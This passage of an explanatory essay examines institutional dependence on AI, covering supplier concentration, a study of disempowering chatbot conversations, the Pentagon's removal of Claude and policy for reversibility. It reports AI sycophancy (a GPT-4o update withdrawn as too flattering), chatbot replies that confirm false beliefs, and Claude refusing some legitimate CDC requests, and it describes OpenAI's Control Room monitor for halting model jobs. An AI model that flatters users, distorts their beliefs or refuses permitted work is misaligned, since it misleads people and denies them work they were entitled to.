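Many agencies may depend on the same model even if they buy from different companies. Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which squares each supplier's percentage share and adds the results. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000.

Suppose five vendors each supply 20% of a country's agencies. Three of them resell the same company's model, and the other two each have their own.

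By vendor: 20² + 20² + 20² + 20² + 20² = 2,000

By model: 60² + 20² + 20² = 4,400

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. That number is five when we count vendors but about 2.3 when we count models. If the shared model and one of the others run on the same company's cloud, the index by cloud is 80² + 20², or 6,800, which is equivalent to about 1.5 suppliers.

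Each of these figures is useful for assessing a different risk. Counting vendors helps if one might go bankrupt, counting models helps if one might have a flaw, and counting clouds helps if a data centre might lose power. Counting models requires asking each vendor which ones it uses, and a vendor may keep this secret or send different requests to different models.

The index also doesn't measure how easily customers can leave. Ten ministries that each depend on a different model would have an index of only 1,000, even if none of them could replace its model. The index by model may also understate the risk of shared mistakes, since competing companies' models can err in the same direction, as Röttger and colleagues found with writing.

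### What an outage can reveal

An unplanned outage lets researchers compare organisations that lost their AI system with similar ones that kept theirs. It is close to a drill, but it affects far more organisations than would agree to one.

Suppose two agencies each decide 400 claims a day. One day Agency A's provider has an outage, and the agency decides only 60. Agency B, which uses another provider, decides 380. The estimated effect of the outage is the change at A minus the change at B:

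(60 − 400) − (380 − 400) = −320

The outage reduced Agency A's output by about 320 decisions, or 80% of a normal day's work. Subtracting the change at Agency B removes the effect of anything that affected both agencies, such as a train strike that kept some staff at home. The comparison fails if B's system relies on the same cloud, because the outage may then have slowed B too.

A short outage can make an organisation look more dependent than it is. Staff who expect the service back by the afternoon may do something else and catch up over the next few days, so researchers should also compare total output for the following week. A short outage can also conceal dependence if staff get through it using work they had already prepared. An organisation that loses no output may have software that automatically switches to another model, which is a real alternative.

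Financial regulators already collect data on technology failures under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Outside suppliers caused a third of the failures in the first annual report, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). This figure covers information technology in general rather than AI specifically, and it doesn't show how much work stopped because of the failures.

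### Indicators for a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues want to track human influence across the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they propose measuring the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of GDP, separately from labour and capital. For culture, they suggest measuring the share of widely consumed content created by people and how many people have close relationships with AI. Their political indicators include AI's role in courts, policymaking and the security forces, and the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it.

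Kulveit and colleagues propose these measures but do not report values for them. They acknowledge that it is hard to judge how well a whole economy or culture serves people when there is nothing outside it to compare it with. They also leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people exert influence from AI that replaces their influence.

AI's share of GDP could fall while dependence grew. If the price of a draft dropped from £2 to 20p, the benefits agency's spending on drafts would fall from £200,000 a year to £20,000, though it would need them just as much. Complex legislation is also an ambiguous sign of dependence, because legislators wrote confusing laws long before AI, and AI may help people understand them.

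Counting decisions "made mainly by AI" requires a rule for cases in which a person clicks "approve". At Agency A and Agency B, a person formally decided every claim. The rule could be based on the share of wrong drafts that staff catch, because this shows whether their approval makes any difference.

### Looking for disempowerment in conversations

Two of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, later worked with Anthropic on a large study of how people use its chatbot. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower someone:

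- **Reality distortion.** The user may come away with false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms that the government is spying on them.
- **Value judgement distortion.** The user hands over a moral judgement, for example by asking whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- **Action distortion.** The user hands over a decision or action that should express their own values, for example by sending a break-up message that Claude wrote.

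A conversation seldom reveals what someone values or what they do afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for distortion. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a test against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because rating a moderate case "severe" would still meet it.

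Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer, but still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

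Signs that distortion had actually happened were less common. Sharma and colleagues found signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of action distortion in 0.018%. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying that the words were not really theirs. The percentages are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report that they regret its advice.

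Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose but stayed below 10%. It rose most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the study could not establish the cause. Personal topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the change in topics does not explain the whole increase. Perhaps different people were leaving ratings. As models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer users will rate a conversation just to complain about one, and troubling personal conversations will make up a larger share of those rated.

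Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to conversations in general. They were much less positive when there were signs that they had acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that was not theirs, but they still gave above-average ratings when they had apparently come to believe something false. User satisfaction is therefore a poor warning sign, and training a model only to win approval might make the problem worse. However, Sharma and colleagues tested one model of the kind that scores replies during training, and choosing replies by its scores did not make disempowering ones much more or less common.

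The study also rated how much people relied on Claude, from those who function normally without it to those who say they cannot get through the day without it. Among users with moderate or severe reliance, about a quarter seemed to have no human support they could or would turn to, and so had few alternatives in Emerson's terms.

Still, single conversations cannot show structural dependence. Suppose a caseworker at the benefits agency pastes in a claim and asks for a draft in the first year, and a colleague does the same in the fifth. The two conversations could be identical even if the agency could have done without the draft in the first year but not in the fifth. The 1.5 million conversations also came only from consumer accounts, and the researchers could not track users across conversations.

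The study's definition of disempowerment also leaves out much structural dependence. If people rely on satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars, Sharma and colleagues do not count them as disempowered, because they still know where they are and can go where they choose. But these people now depend on whoever runs the satellites. Sharma and colleagues leave structural disempowerment, in which AI narrows what people can do, to future research.

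### Who is able to take the readings?

Anthropic could examine these conversations because it runs the service. Sharma and colleagues published the instructions they gave the rating model, so other providers could repeat the study. An outsider would need a provider's cooperation to do so.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* offers a way to describe this limitation by separating authority over a test's design from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computers, data, funding and model access it needs. An evaluator has full authority over the infrastructure only if no provider can withdraw it at will. In twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa and three international testing exercises, evaluators who controlled only the design never had more than partial independence. For example, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks and translated data for a 2025 test of AI agents, but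 there is no record that it ran any of the models.

The benefits agency could lose its measure of dependence if it relies on the provider's own reports, since the provider can change or withdraw them. Staff lists and switch-off drills are better because the agency can use them without the provider's help. But an agency cannot find out by itself how many others use the same model.

### How financial regulators find critical suppliers

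Regulators can require organisations to disclose which technology services they use. Under DORA, which has applied since January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial firms keep registers of their contracts for these services. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) reports that three European authorities collected these registers and used them to identify suppliers critical to the whole financial system.

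The European Supervisory Authorities' two-step assessment of technology suppliers considered a supplier's importance to the financial system, how easily firms could replace it, how concentrated their reliance was, and the range of services it provided, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. A supplier has six weeks to object before the authorities make a final decision, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*. In November 2025 the authorities published a list of 19 companies. They include large cloud firms, data-centre and network operators, and suppliers of specialised financial technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025).

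Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that the list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) links the possible change to financial firms' growing dependence on these developers. Once a company is listed, its lead overseer can demand information, carry out inspections and make recommendations.

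Britain has a similar system for "critical third parties", whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The government designated four cloud providers in July 2026. Nikhil Rathi, head of the Financial Conduct Authority, warned that a single failure could spread when thousands of firms share a provider, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the government added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November. None of the nine is a specialist AI developer. Oversight also applies only to particular services, so regulators do not necessarily oversee every AI model that a designated cloud firm offers.

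The European criteria come closer to measuring dependence than usage figures do, because they include how easily firms could replace a supplier. But a bank's contract may be with a software company that uses another company's model, so regulators need to record both companies. Business Quarter notes that financial firms have to consider such indirect dependence. DORA also excludes purely domestic providers, even though one could be hard to replace in its own country.

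Both systems deal mainly with the danger that a service will fail. If every bank used the same model to assess loans, the model might run for years without failing while the same applicants were rejected everywhere. To detect that, regulators would have to compare the banks' decisions as well as their contracts. Both systems also cover only finance, so neither would detect what has happened at the benefits agency.

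### A scorecard for the benefits agency

The agency could measure its own dependence, provided it decides in advance which results are dangerous. Suppose 30% of its claims come from people with no other income, and the provider can end the contract at three months' notice. The agency should then always be able to decide at least 30% of claims by hand, and it should raise the alarm early enough to keep its capacity from falling below that level.

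| | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drafts used** | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| **Claims decided within ten days** | 80% | 97% | 98% |
| **Fallback capacity, from the staff list** | 100% | 50% (alarm) | 10% (alarm) |
| **Fallback capacity, from a drill** | 98% | 42% (alarm) | 7% (alarm) |
| **Time to install another supplier's system** | 2 months | 6 months (alarm) | 9 months (alarm) |
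| **Wrong drafts that staff catch** | 90% | 60% | 10% (alarm) |
| **Model behind the backup supplier's system** | Different | Different | The same (alarm) |
| **Time to change the earnings rule in every draft** | 1 day | 1 week | 1 week |

A manager who saw only the first two rows would think the system was a success, and in a sense it is. The last row is a better reason for reassurance, because it shows that people can still change what the system decides by giving it instructions. If the drafts stopped following those instructions, that would be more alarming than any other reading here, because the agency would have lost control of the system as well as the means to replace it.

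The staff-list figure of 50% in the third year is well above the 30% minimum, but it was 80% a year earlier. If it keeps falling by 30 percentage points a year, it will reach the minimum in eight months. If recruiting new caseworkers takes three months and training them takes another six, the agency is already a month too late to have them ready by then.

The share of wrong drafts that staff catch should cause alarm when staff spoil as many drafts as they correct, as happened at Agency B. Catching 60 per cent of wrong drafts is disappointing, but the checks are probably still useful at that rate. The backup supplier became a problem in the fifth year, when it replaced its own model with the one the agency already used. It might still help if the agency's vendor went bankrupt, but not if the model failed.

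The agency should not add these readings together, because a good score for speed would partly cancel a bad one for fallback capacity. It should also act on the earliest alarm it can confirm. In the third year, it still has 100 caseworkers who can decide claims unaided. If half of them taught two trainees each, one six-month course would bring the number back to 200. In the fifth year, with only 20 such caseworkers left, the agency would need four courses in a row.

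## What happens when an institution removes an AI system it relies on?

An organisation can only estimate how hard it would be to stop using an AI system until it tries. The US Department of Defense removed Anthropic's Claude models from its networks in 2026, which took about seven months. Other companies' AI models took over Claude's work, so the department still depended on AI, though no longer on Anthropic.

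### How Claude became part of military work

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to a DefenseScoop report on Anthropic's later court case (Vincent, 2026), it was the first frontier model on classified government networks, where it was deployed through Anthropic's partnership with Amazon Web Services and the software company Palantir. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

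At the Pentagon, Claude mostly turned raw information into readable summaries. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, explains in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent and could not launch a weapon. But people had built a lot on top of it. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which supplies militaries with intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, used prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. Pentagon developers also used Claude Code to write software, and had created agents that searched vast amounts of data.

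Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, later said it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to rely on a single model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic, because the model might have fallen behind its rivals (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### A dispute over two uses

Anthropic's terms prohibited the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human intervention. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits and could not see how the military used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

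In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. He was treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

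Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 5 March his chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, which set the deadline at 1 September. (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates this order 6 March, which would make the deadline 2 September.)

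Emerson's rule helps explain why both sides could make threats. Trump warned of criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out, a sign that the military still needed its cooperation. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The military's dependence on Claude kept the system in use for months after Hegseth called it a security risk, but did not win Anthropic the contract terms it wanted.

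### Some left in days, others in months

Civilian agencies stopped using Anthropic's models much faster than the military did. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. On 2 March, after the order, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The court record does not show how much work these agencies lost, so the removal may have been disruptive even where it was fast.

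Lockheed Martin, a large weapons manufacturer, expected "minimal impacts" because none of its work depended on a single supplier of language models, according to *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026). This was the company's forecast in the first week, but it fits Michael's later view of what the Pentagon had done wrong.

Many people who worked with Claude at the Pentagon did not want to lose it. In March an IT contractor told Reuters that career staff hated the decision to remove it because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". Some staff delayed the change because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Other staff complied to protect their careers. Some went back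 to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, so they could still do some of the work without Claude, though nobody reported how much slower it became.

Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. On that estimate, a process that started in March 2026 would end between March and September 2027.

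The Pentagon finished much sooner. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% had moved, that Maven had moved months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 5 October *Pentágono corta com a Anthropic* (Ferreira, 2026) reported, citing the BBC, that the department had completely stopped using Claude. The report came 34 days after the 1 September deadline, but if the last systems moved at the end of September, as Michael had planned, the removal was about four weeks late.

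The Pentagon may have beaten Saunders's estimate because it hurried its approvals, or because many of the changes were smaller than replacing a whole system. It also had an early start, since OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the ban. Michael's figure warrants some caution because he did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. He had also led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had an interest in describing the move as a success.

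Technical difficulty may not explain all of the delay. On 26 March a federal court in California temporarily blocked the ban but left the Pentagon free to choose other providers. On 3 September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklisting, which gave little reason to expect a settlement (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

### What was easy and what was hard

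A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models", and the magazine reported that a swap takes minutes. It took longer to get the replacement approved, rebuild what people had made with Claude, and retrain them.

Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. But the department would have needed some approvals even if it had kept Claude and only upgraded it. According to the California court, cloud companies and the department test every new Claude model before anyone may use it in operations.

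Removing the model also meant rebuilding the workflows. One of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven's software. A prompt that makes one model produce a list may make another produce three paragraphs, and any program that expects a list will then fail. Developers also stood to lose the agents they had made.

Retraining staff is harder to schedule because people learn a model's weaknesses by using it. Kahn worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. Suppose Claude made 20 errors in 1,000 summaries and experienced users caught 90% of them, leaving 2. If a new model made 10 errors in the same number of summaries but users caught only half, 5 would remain. A more accurate model could therefore produce worse results until users learned its weaknesses.

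It is unclear whether the replacements were better or worse than Claude. In March a contractor complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. The models may have improved between those months, but neither man offered measurements.

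### One AI model gave way to others

On 31 August, the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). This gives each company less power over the department, because the department can turn to the others.

Replacing one AI system with another does not make the department any better at working without AI. If the benefits agency replaced its drafting system with a rival's in the fifth year, its fallback capacity would still be 10%.

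Some Pentagon officials wanted to use AI more. One told Vincent that staff could not bring work into the office unless they had run it through AI at least once. Another, who paid for Claude at home, estimated that they could use it to do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference more to missing features than to the models, because GenAI.mil could not build agents or work inside an email inbox. Adding those features would make the portal more useful and harder to give up.

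In April, during the government's phase-out of Anthropic, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy the company's new model, Mythos. The California court noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

### Is a provider's influence a security risk?

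Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and two courts reached different results. On 27 August the California court set aside the designation under the narrower law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". It found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. It also accepted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once it was running on military systems.

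The other designation stayed in force while Anthropic challenged it, because a federal appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September that court upheld it by two votes to one. The majority read a broader law from 2018 as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working, even with good motives. When Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny reports. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also feared "overly constrained" models might shut down and make military operations fail.

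Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant the request, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

The two rulings do not conflict on how the technology works. A provider may be unable to alter the copy a customer is running but still decide what the next version will do, which matters to any customer that needs updates. Even well-meant design choices can hinder a customer's work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

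But every company that trains models has this influence. The government conceded in California that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether it trusted the company. Changing providers changed who could influence the Pentagon's models, and using several limited how much damage any one provider could do. The Pentagon could not remove this influence while it relied on companies to train the models.

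### Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment

Replacing physical equipment can take much longer. Many small American phone companies, most of them rural, had built their networks with inexpensive equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. The government feared that China could use this equipment for spying or sabotage, so in March 2020 a law created a programme to reimburse such companies for removing and replacing it.

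Congress provided $1.9 billion that December. In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which ran the programme, put the cost at $4.98 billion, $3.08 billion more than Congress had provided. The FCC could pay most companies only about 40% of their approved costs. Congress did not cover the shortfall until December 2024, almost five years after the law, and many companies still had equipment to remove. Companies were supposed to finish within a year of their first payment, but the FCC granted many extensions to those that were short of money, parts or qualified crews.

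A phone company has to send people to every mast and keep its customers connected while they work, whereas the Pentagon could install another model on computers that were already running. An organisation that wanted to change its cloud provider or the kind of chip it used might face a task more like the phone company's.

Money made a difference too. The Pentagon spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year and had several large companies competing to replace Anthropic. A rural phone company that received 40% of its costs had to find the rest of the money or wait. The benefits agency is more like the phone company, because its ministry has already cut its budget. Like the Pentagon, the phone companies still needed the kind of product they were removing, so they bought network equipment from other manufacturers.

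### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described GPT-4o as a friend they had lost. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. The model had stayed in ChatGPT for about six months after the first attempt to withdraw it.

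There is no sign that GPT-4o did anything to secure this reprieve. Its users campaigned for it because they liked it, partly because OpenAI had trained it to be agreeable. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made it too flattering. People's attachment to a model can therefore affect what a company does even if the model has no plan to survive.

The users had influence because OpenAI needed their subscriptions and they could cancel them. By February few of them still chose GPT-4o, so OpenAI had less to lose by removing it. But the 0.1% figure understates how many people might have wanted the model, because OpenAI had made newer models the default and offered GPT-4o only to paying users. Even 0.1% of a service's hundreds of millions of users can be hundreds of thousands of people.

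Pentagon staff had less influence over their employer than these customers had over OpenAI. Staff could delay the removal of Claude, but they could not take their business elsewhere, and those who openly refused risked their jobs.

### What three cases can establish

The Pentagon's experience shows that an institution can remove an AI model after building important work around it, and that the removal can be much quicker than experts predict. The cases of GPT-4o and the phone companies show that users' affection or a shortage of money can delay a removal that the people in charge have already decided on.

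Three cases cannot show how often organisations succeed in removing a system they rely on, because all three attracted attention when someone tried to remove something. If 100 organisations wanted to drop an AI system and 90 gave up after seeing the estimated cost, outsiders would hear mainly about the other ten. The known cases therefore probably over-represent successful exits.

Claude had also been on the Pentagon's classified networks for less than two years when Hegseth signed the designation, so many staff must have remembered how to do their jobs without it. In that respect the Pentagon was more like the benefits agency in its second year than in its fifth. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also repeatedly offered to help with the transition, which a provider that went bankrupt overnight could not do.

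None of the three institutions tried to replace AI with people. The Pentagon came closest when some of its staff returned to Excel, but no figures have been published on how much they got done. The department ordered its contractors to assess and report how far they relied on Anthropic's products. Those reports could help researchers estimate how difficult it would be to stop using a model, especially if the contractors also recorded what their staff could still do without one.

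## What would keep dependence on AI reversible?

The benefits agency could easily have dropped its AI system in the first year, but it had no reason to. By the fifth year it might have had good reasons, but it could no longer manage without the system. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in 1980. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes him as writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time everyone can see the need, change has become slow and expensive.

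*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers and legislators could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. Now the harm is obvious, but so much else relies on cars that changing them is hard. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that by this stage the technology has also gained supporters with an interest in keeping it.

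Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended decisions that let people discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists the features he associated with inflexible technologies: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. A customer renting an AI model faces none of these. The agency could start using one within weeks and cancel it almost as fast. The inflexibility built up later, in the agency's own staffing and procedures, where a buyer comparing products would not have looked for it.

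Croy objects that reversibility costs money, and that nobody can work out how much to spend on it without some idea of what will go wrong, since the mistakes might turn out to be trivial. Croy more modestly advises making sure that at least some of the options under development are easy to reverse. The objection is partly right, but dependence is easier to predict than the harm it may lead to. The agency doesn't have to know whether its provider will triple the price, go bankrupt or train a worse model, because it would want to be able to leave in all three cases. It does have to guess how likely they are before deciding how much to spend.

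### Stopping a system and doing without it

Being able to switch off an AI system is different from being able to manage without it. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that tracks the jobs the company's models carry out across its research infrastructure and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

When a monitoring system finds a problem with a job, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if it doesn't. The refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions, as 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026) explains. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service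 returns. OpenAI has separate arrangements for shutting down the services it sells to customers.

This is a useful protection against a model that misbehaves during research. OpenAI can refuse every request when in doubt because halting an experiment mostly delays its own researchers. If the benefits agency installed the same kind of switch in its fifth year, a fault in the switch would stop 90% of its decisions. The agency could turn the system off in 35 seconds and then need nine months to install another.

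Making an AI system easy to give up means changing the relationship between the people who rely on it and its supplier. Emerson identified four changes that make such a relationship less one-sided. The weaker party can want the service less or find it elsewhere. It can also join with others in its position, so that the stronger party has nobody else to turn to, or it can offer something the stronger party values and so become more needed. The first two changes reduce the weaker party's dependence, while the other two improve its bargaining position but may not make it any easier to leave.

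### Wanting the service less

Supplying more of something can make people need more of it. Collingridge described planners who built power stations in case demand for electricity grew. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, so demand grew and the planners seemed to have been right. Genus and Stirling report that he called this the "hedging circle". The benefits agency did something similar when it promised claimants an answer within ten days because AI drafts made that possible. It could have promised thirty days and still usually answered within ten. It would then have broken far fewer promises during a two-week outage, though claimants would have been less certain when their money would come.

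Governments can also reserve some decisions for people. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation might try to get round this by having someone else sign off on the result. In 2023 the EU's highest court limited this workaround by ruling that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which lenders heavily rely.

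A rule like this protects individuals better than it protects skills. A caseworker who carefully reads and approves every draft may satisfy the law but get no practice at deciding a claim from scratch. To preserve that skill, the rule would have to make the caseworker decide before seeing the draft. If the agency reserved its 10,000 most complicated claims for people, it would need at least 20 caseworkers, each deciding 500 a year. Six could approve the same number of drafts, so the agency would be under constant pressure to classify fewer claims as complicated.

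### Paying for people who can still do the work

The agency's own staff are the hardest alternative for a provider to take away. Suppose the agency wants 60 caseworkers who can decide claims unaided. They could handle 30,000 claims a year, or 30% of the total, which is enough to cover everyone who has no other income.

To stay in practice, each of them decides 50 claims a year without a draft, or about one a week. This takes a tenth of their time, or 6 staff-years altogether. The same 3,000 claims would have taken about 1.8 staff-years with drafts, so the practice costs 4.2 extra staff-years. If six caseworkers leave each year, training their replacements for six months takes 3 staff-years of the trainees' time. It also takes 1.5 staff-years of teaching, with one teacher for every two trainees. If a caseworker costs £40,000 a year, the whole scheme costs:

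4.2 + 3 + 1.5 = 8.7 staff-years

8.7 × £40,000 = £348,000 a year

The agency saves £5.6 million a year in wages by cutting its staff from 200 to 60, and spends £200,000 of that on drafts. The scheme would use about 6% of the remaining £5.4 million.

Keeping caseworkers in practice would cost more if the agency started late. In the fifth year, 40 of the 60 caseworkers would need six months of training from the 20 who still have the skill. The agency would have to pay for 30 staff-years of cover while all 60 were learning or teaching. That would add £1.2 million to the cost of keeping them in practice afterwards.

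The money buys protection against a long interruption. If the agency went six months between AI systems, 60 practised caseworkers could decide 15,000 of the 50,000 claims, including all those from people with no other income, whereas 20 could decide only 5,000. The scheme would spare 10,000 of the poorest claimants a long wait, but 35,000 other people would still wait. If the agency chose to give up AI altogether, it could train enough people to return to 200 caseworkers in one year instead of two, provided it could recruit them.

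Whether this is good value depends on how often such an interruption happens, and Croy's objection is strongest on this point. At one chance in 20 each year, the agency would spend an average of £696 for each of the 10,000 people it spared. At one in 100 it would spend £3,480. Nobody has the data to choose between these figures. But the scheme also has benefits that don't depend on an interruption, such as a stronger bargaining position when the provider wants to raise its price.

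Some evidence suggests that regular practice preserves skills. The Norwegian doctors who expected to return to working without detection software showed no clear loss of skill, though the trial was small. In 2015 the US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars, about a decade after dropping them, partly for fear of attacks on satellite navigation. An organisation can therefore revive a skill it has abandoned, as long as somebody still knows how to teach it.

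The scheme could fail without anyone noticing. Caseworkers short of time might copy out a chatbot's draft. They might also work more slowly than the agency assumes. In the fifth-year drill, staff produced only 72% as many correct decisions as the plan predicted. At that rate, the agency would need 84 caseworkers to cover 30% of its claims. A ministry looking for savings would see the agency paying nearly nine extra salaries for no extra output in an ordinary year.

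### Other suppliers and the right to leave

Using two providers is usually cheaper than keeping people in practice. If each is down on 1% of days and their failures are independent, both will be down on about one day in 10,000. The agency has to connect and test two systems, and it may lose a bulk discount. Genus and Stirling describe the same trade-off in Collingridge's work, where many small units make it easier to change course than a few large ones but sacrifice economies of scale. The second provider adds no protection if it turns out to run the same model on the same cloud, and having two providers doesn't help staff remember how to work without AI.

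A customer also needs its records in a form another supplier can read. The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud and similar data-processing services the right to switch providers. As adopted, the law lets a provider require up to two months' notice. The provider must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer can also ask for longer. From January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching.

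These rules mainly shorten the provider's part of the switch. An agency that needed nine months to choose, connect and test a replacement would still need most of that time. The right to take data away also does not cover the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property. The agency could recover its claims and past drafts, but perhaps not a model that the provider had adapted to the agency's work.

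The EU's rules for financial firms, known as DORA, go further by making firms plan in advance how they would leave a technology provider. Article 28, as reproduced by Springlex (2022), requires exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions. The plans must be comprehensive, documented, sufficiently tested and periodically reviewed, according to Codekeeper's *What you need to build for your DORA Article 28 exit strategy*. Codekeeper sells exit services, so it has an interest in stressing testing, but it is right that an untested plan may not work.

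RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* suggests, as a practical standard, that a firm should be able to leave a service without interrupting the function for longer than it can tolerate. Suppose a bank can manage for four hours without its fraud-detection model, but installing another takes three weeks. Even if the bank is free to end the contract tomorrow, it can't leave in practice unless it has a second model already running or enough people to check suspicious payments for three weeks.

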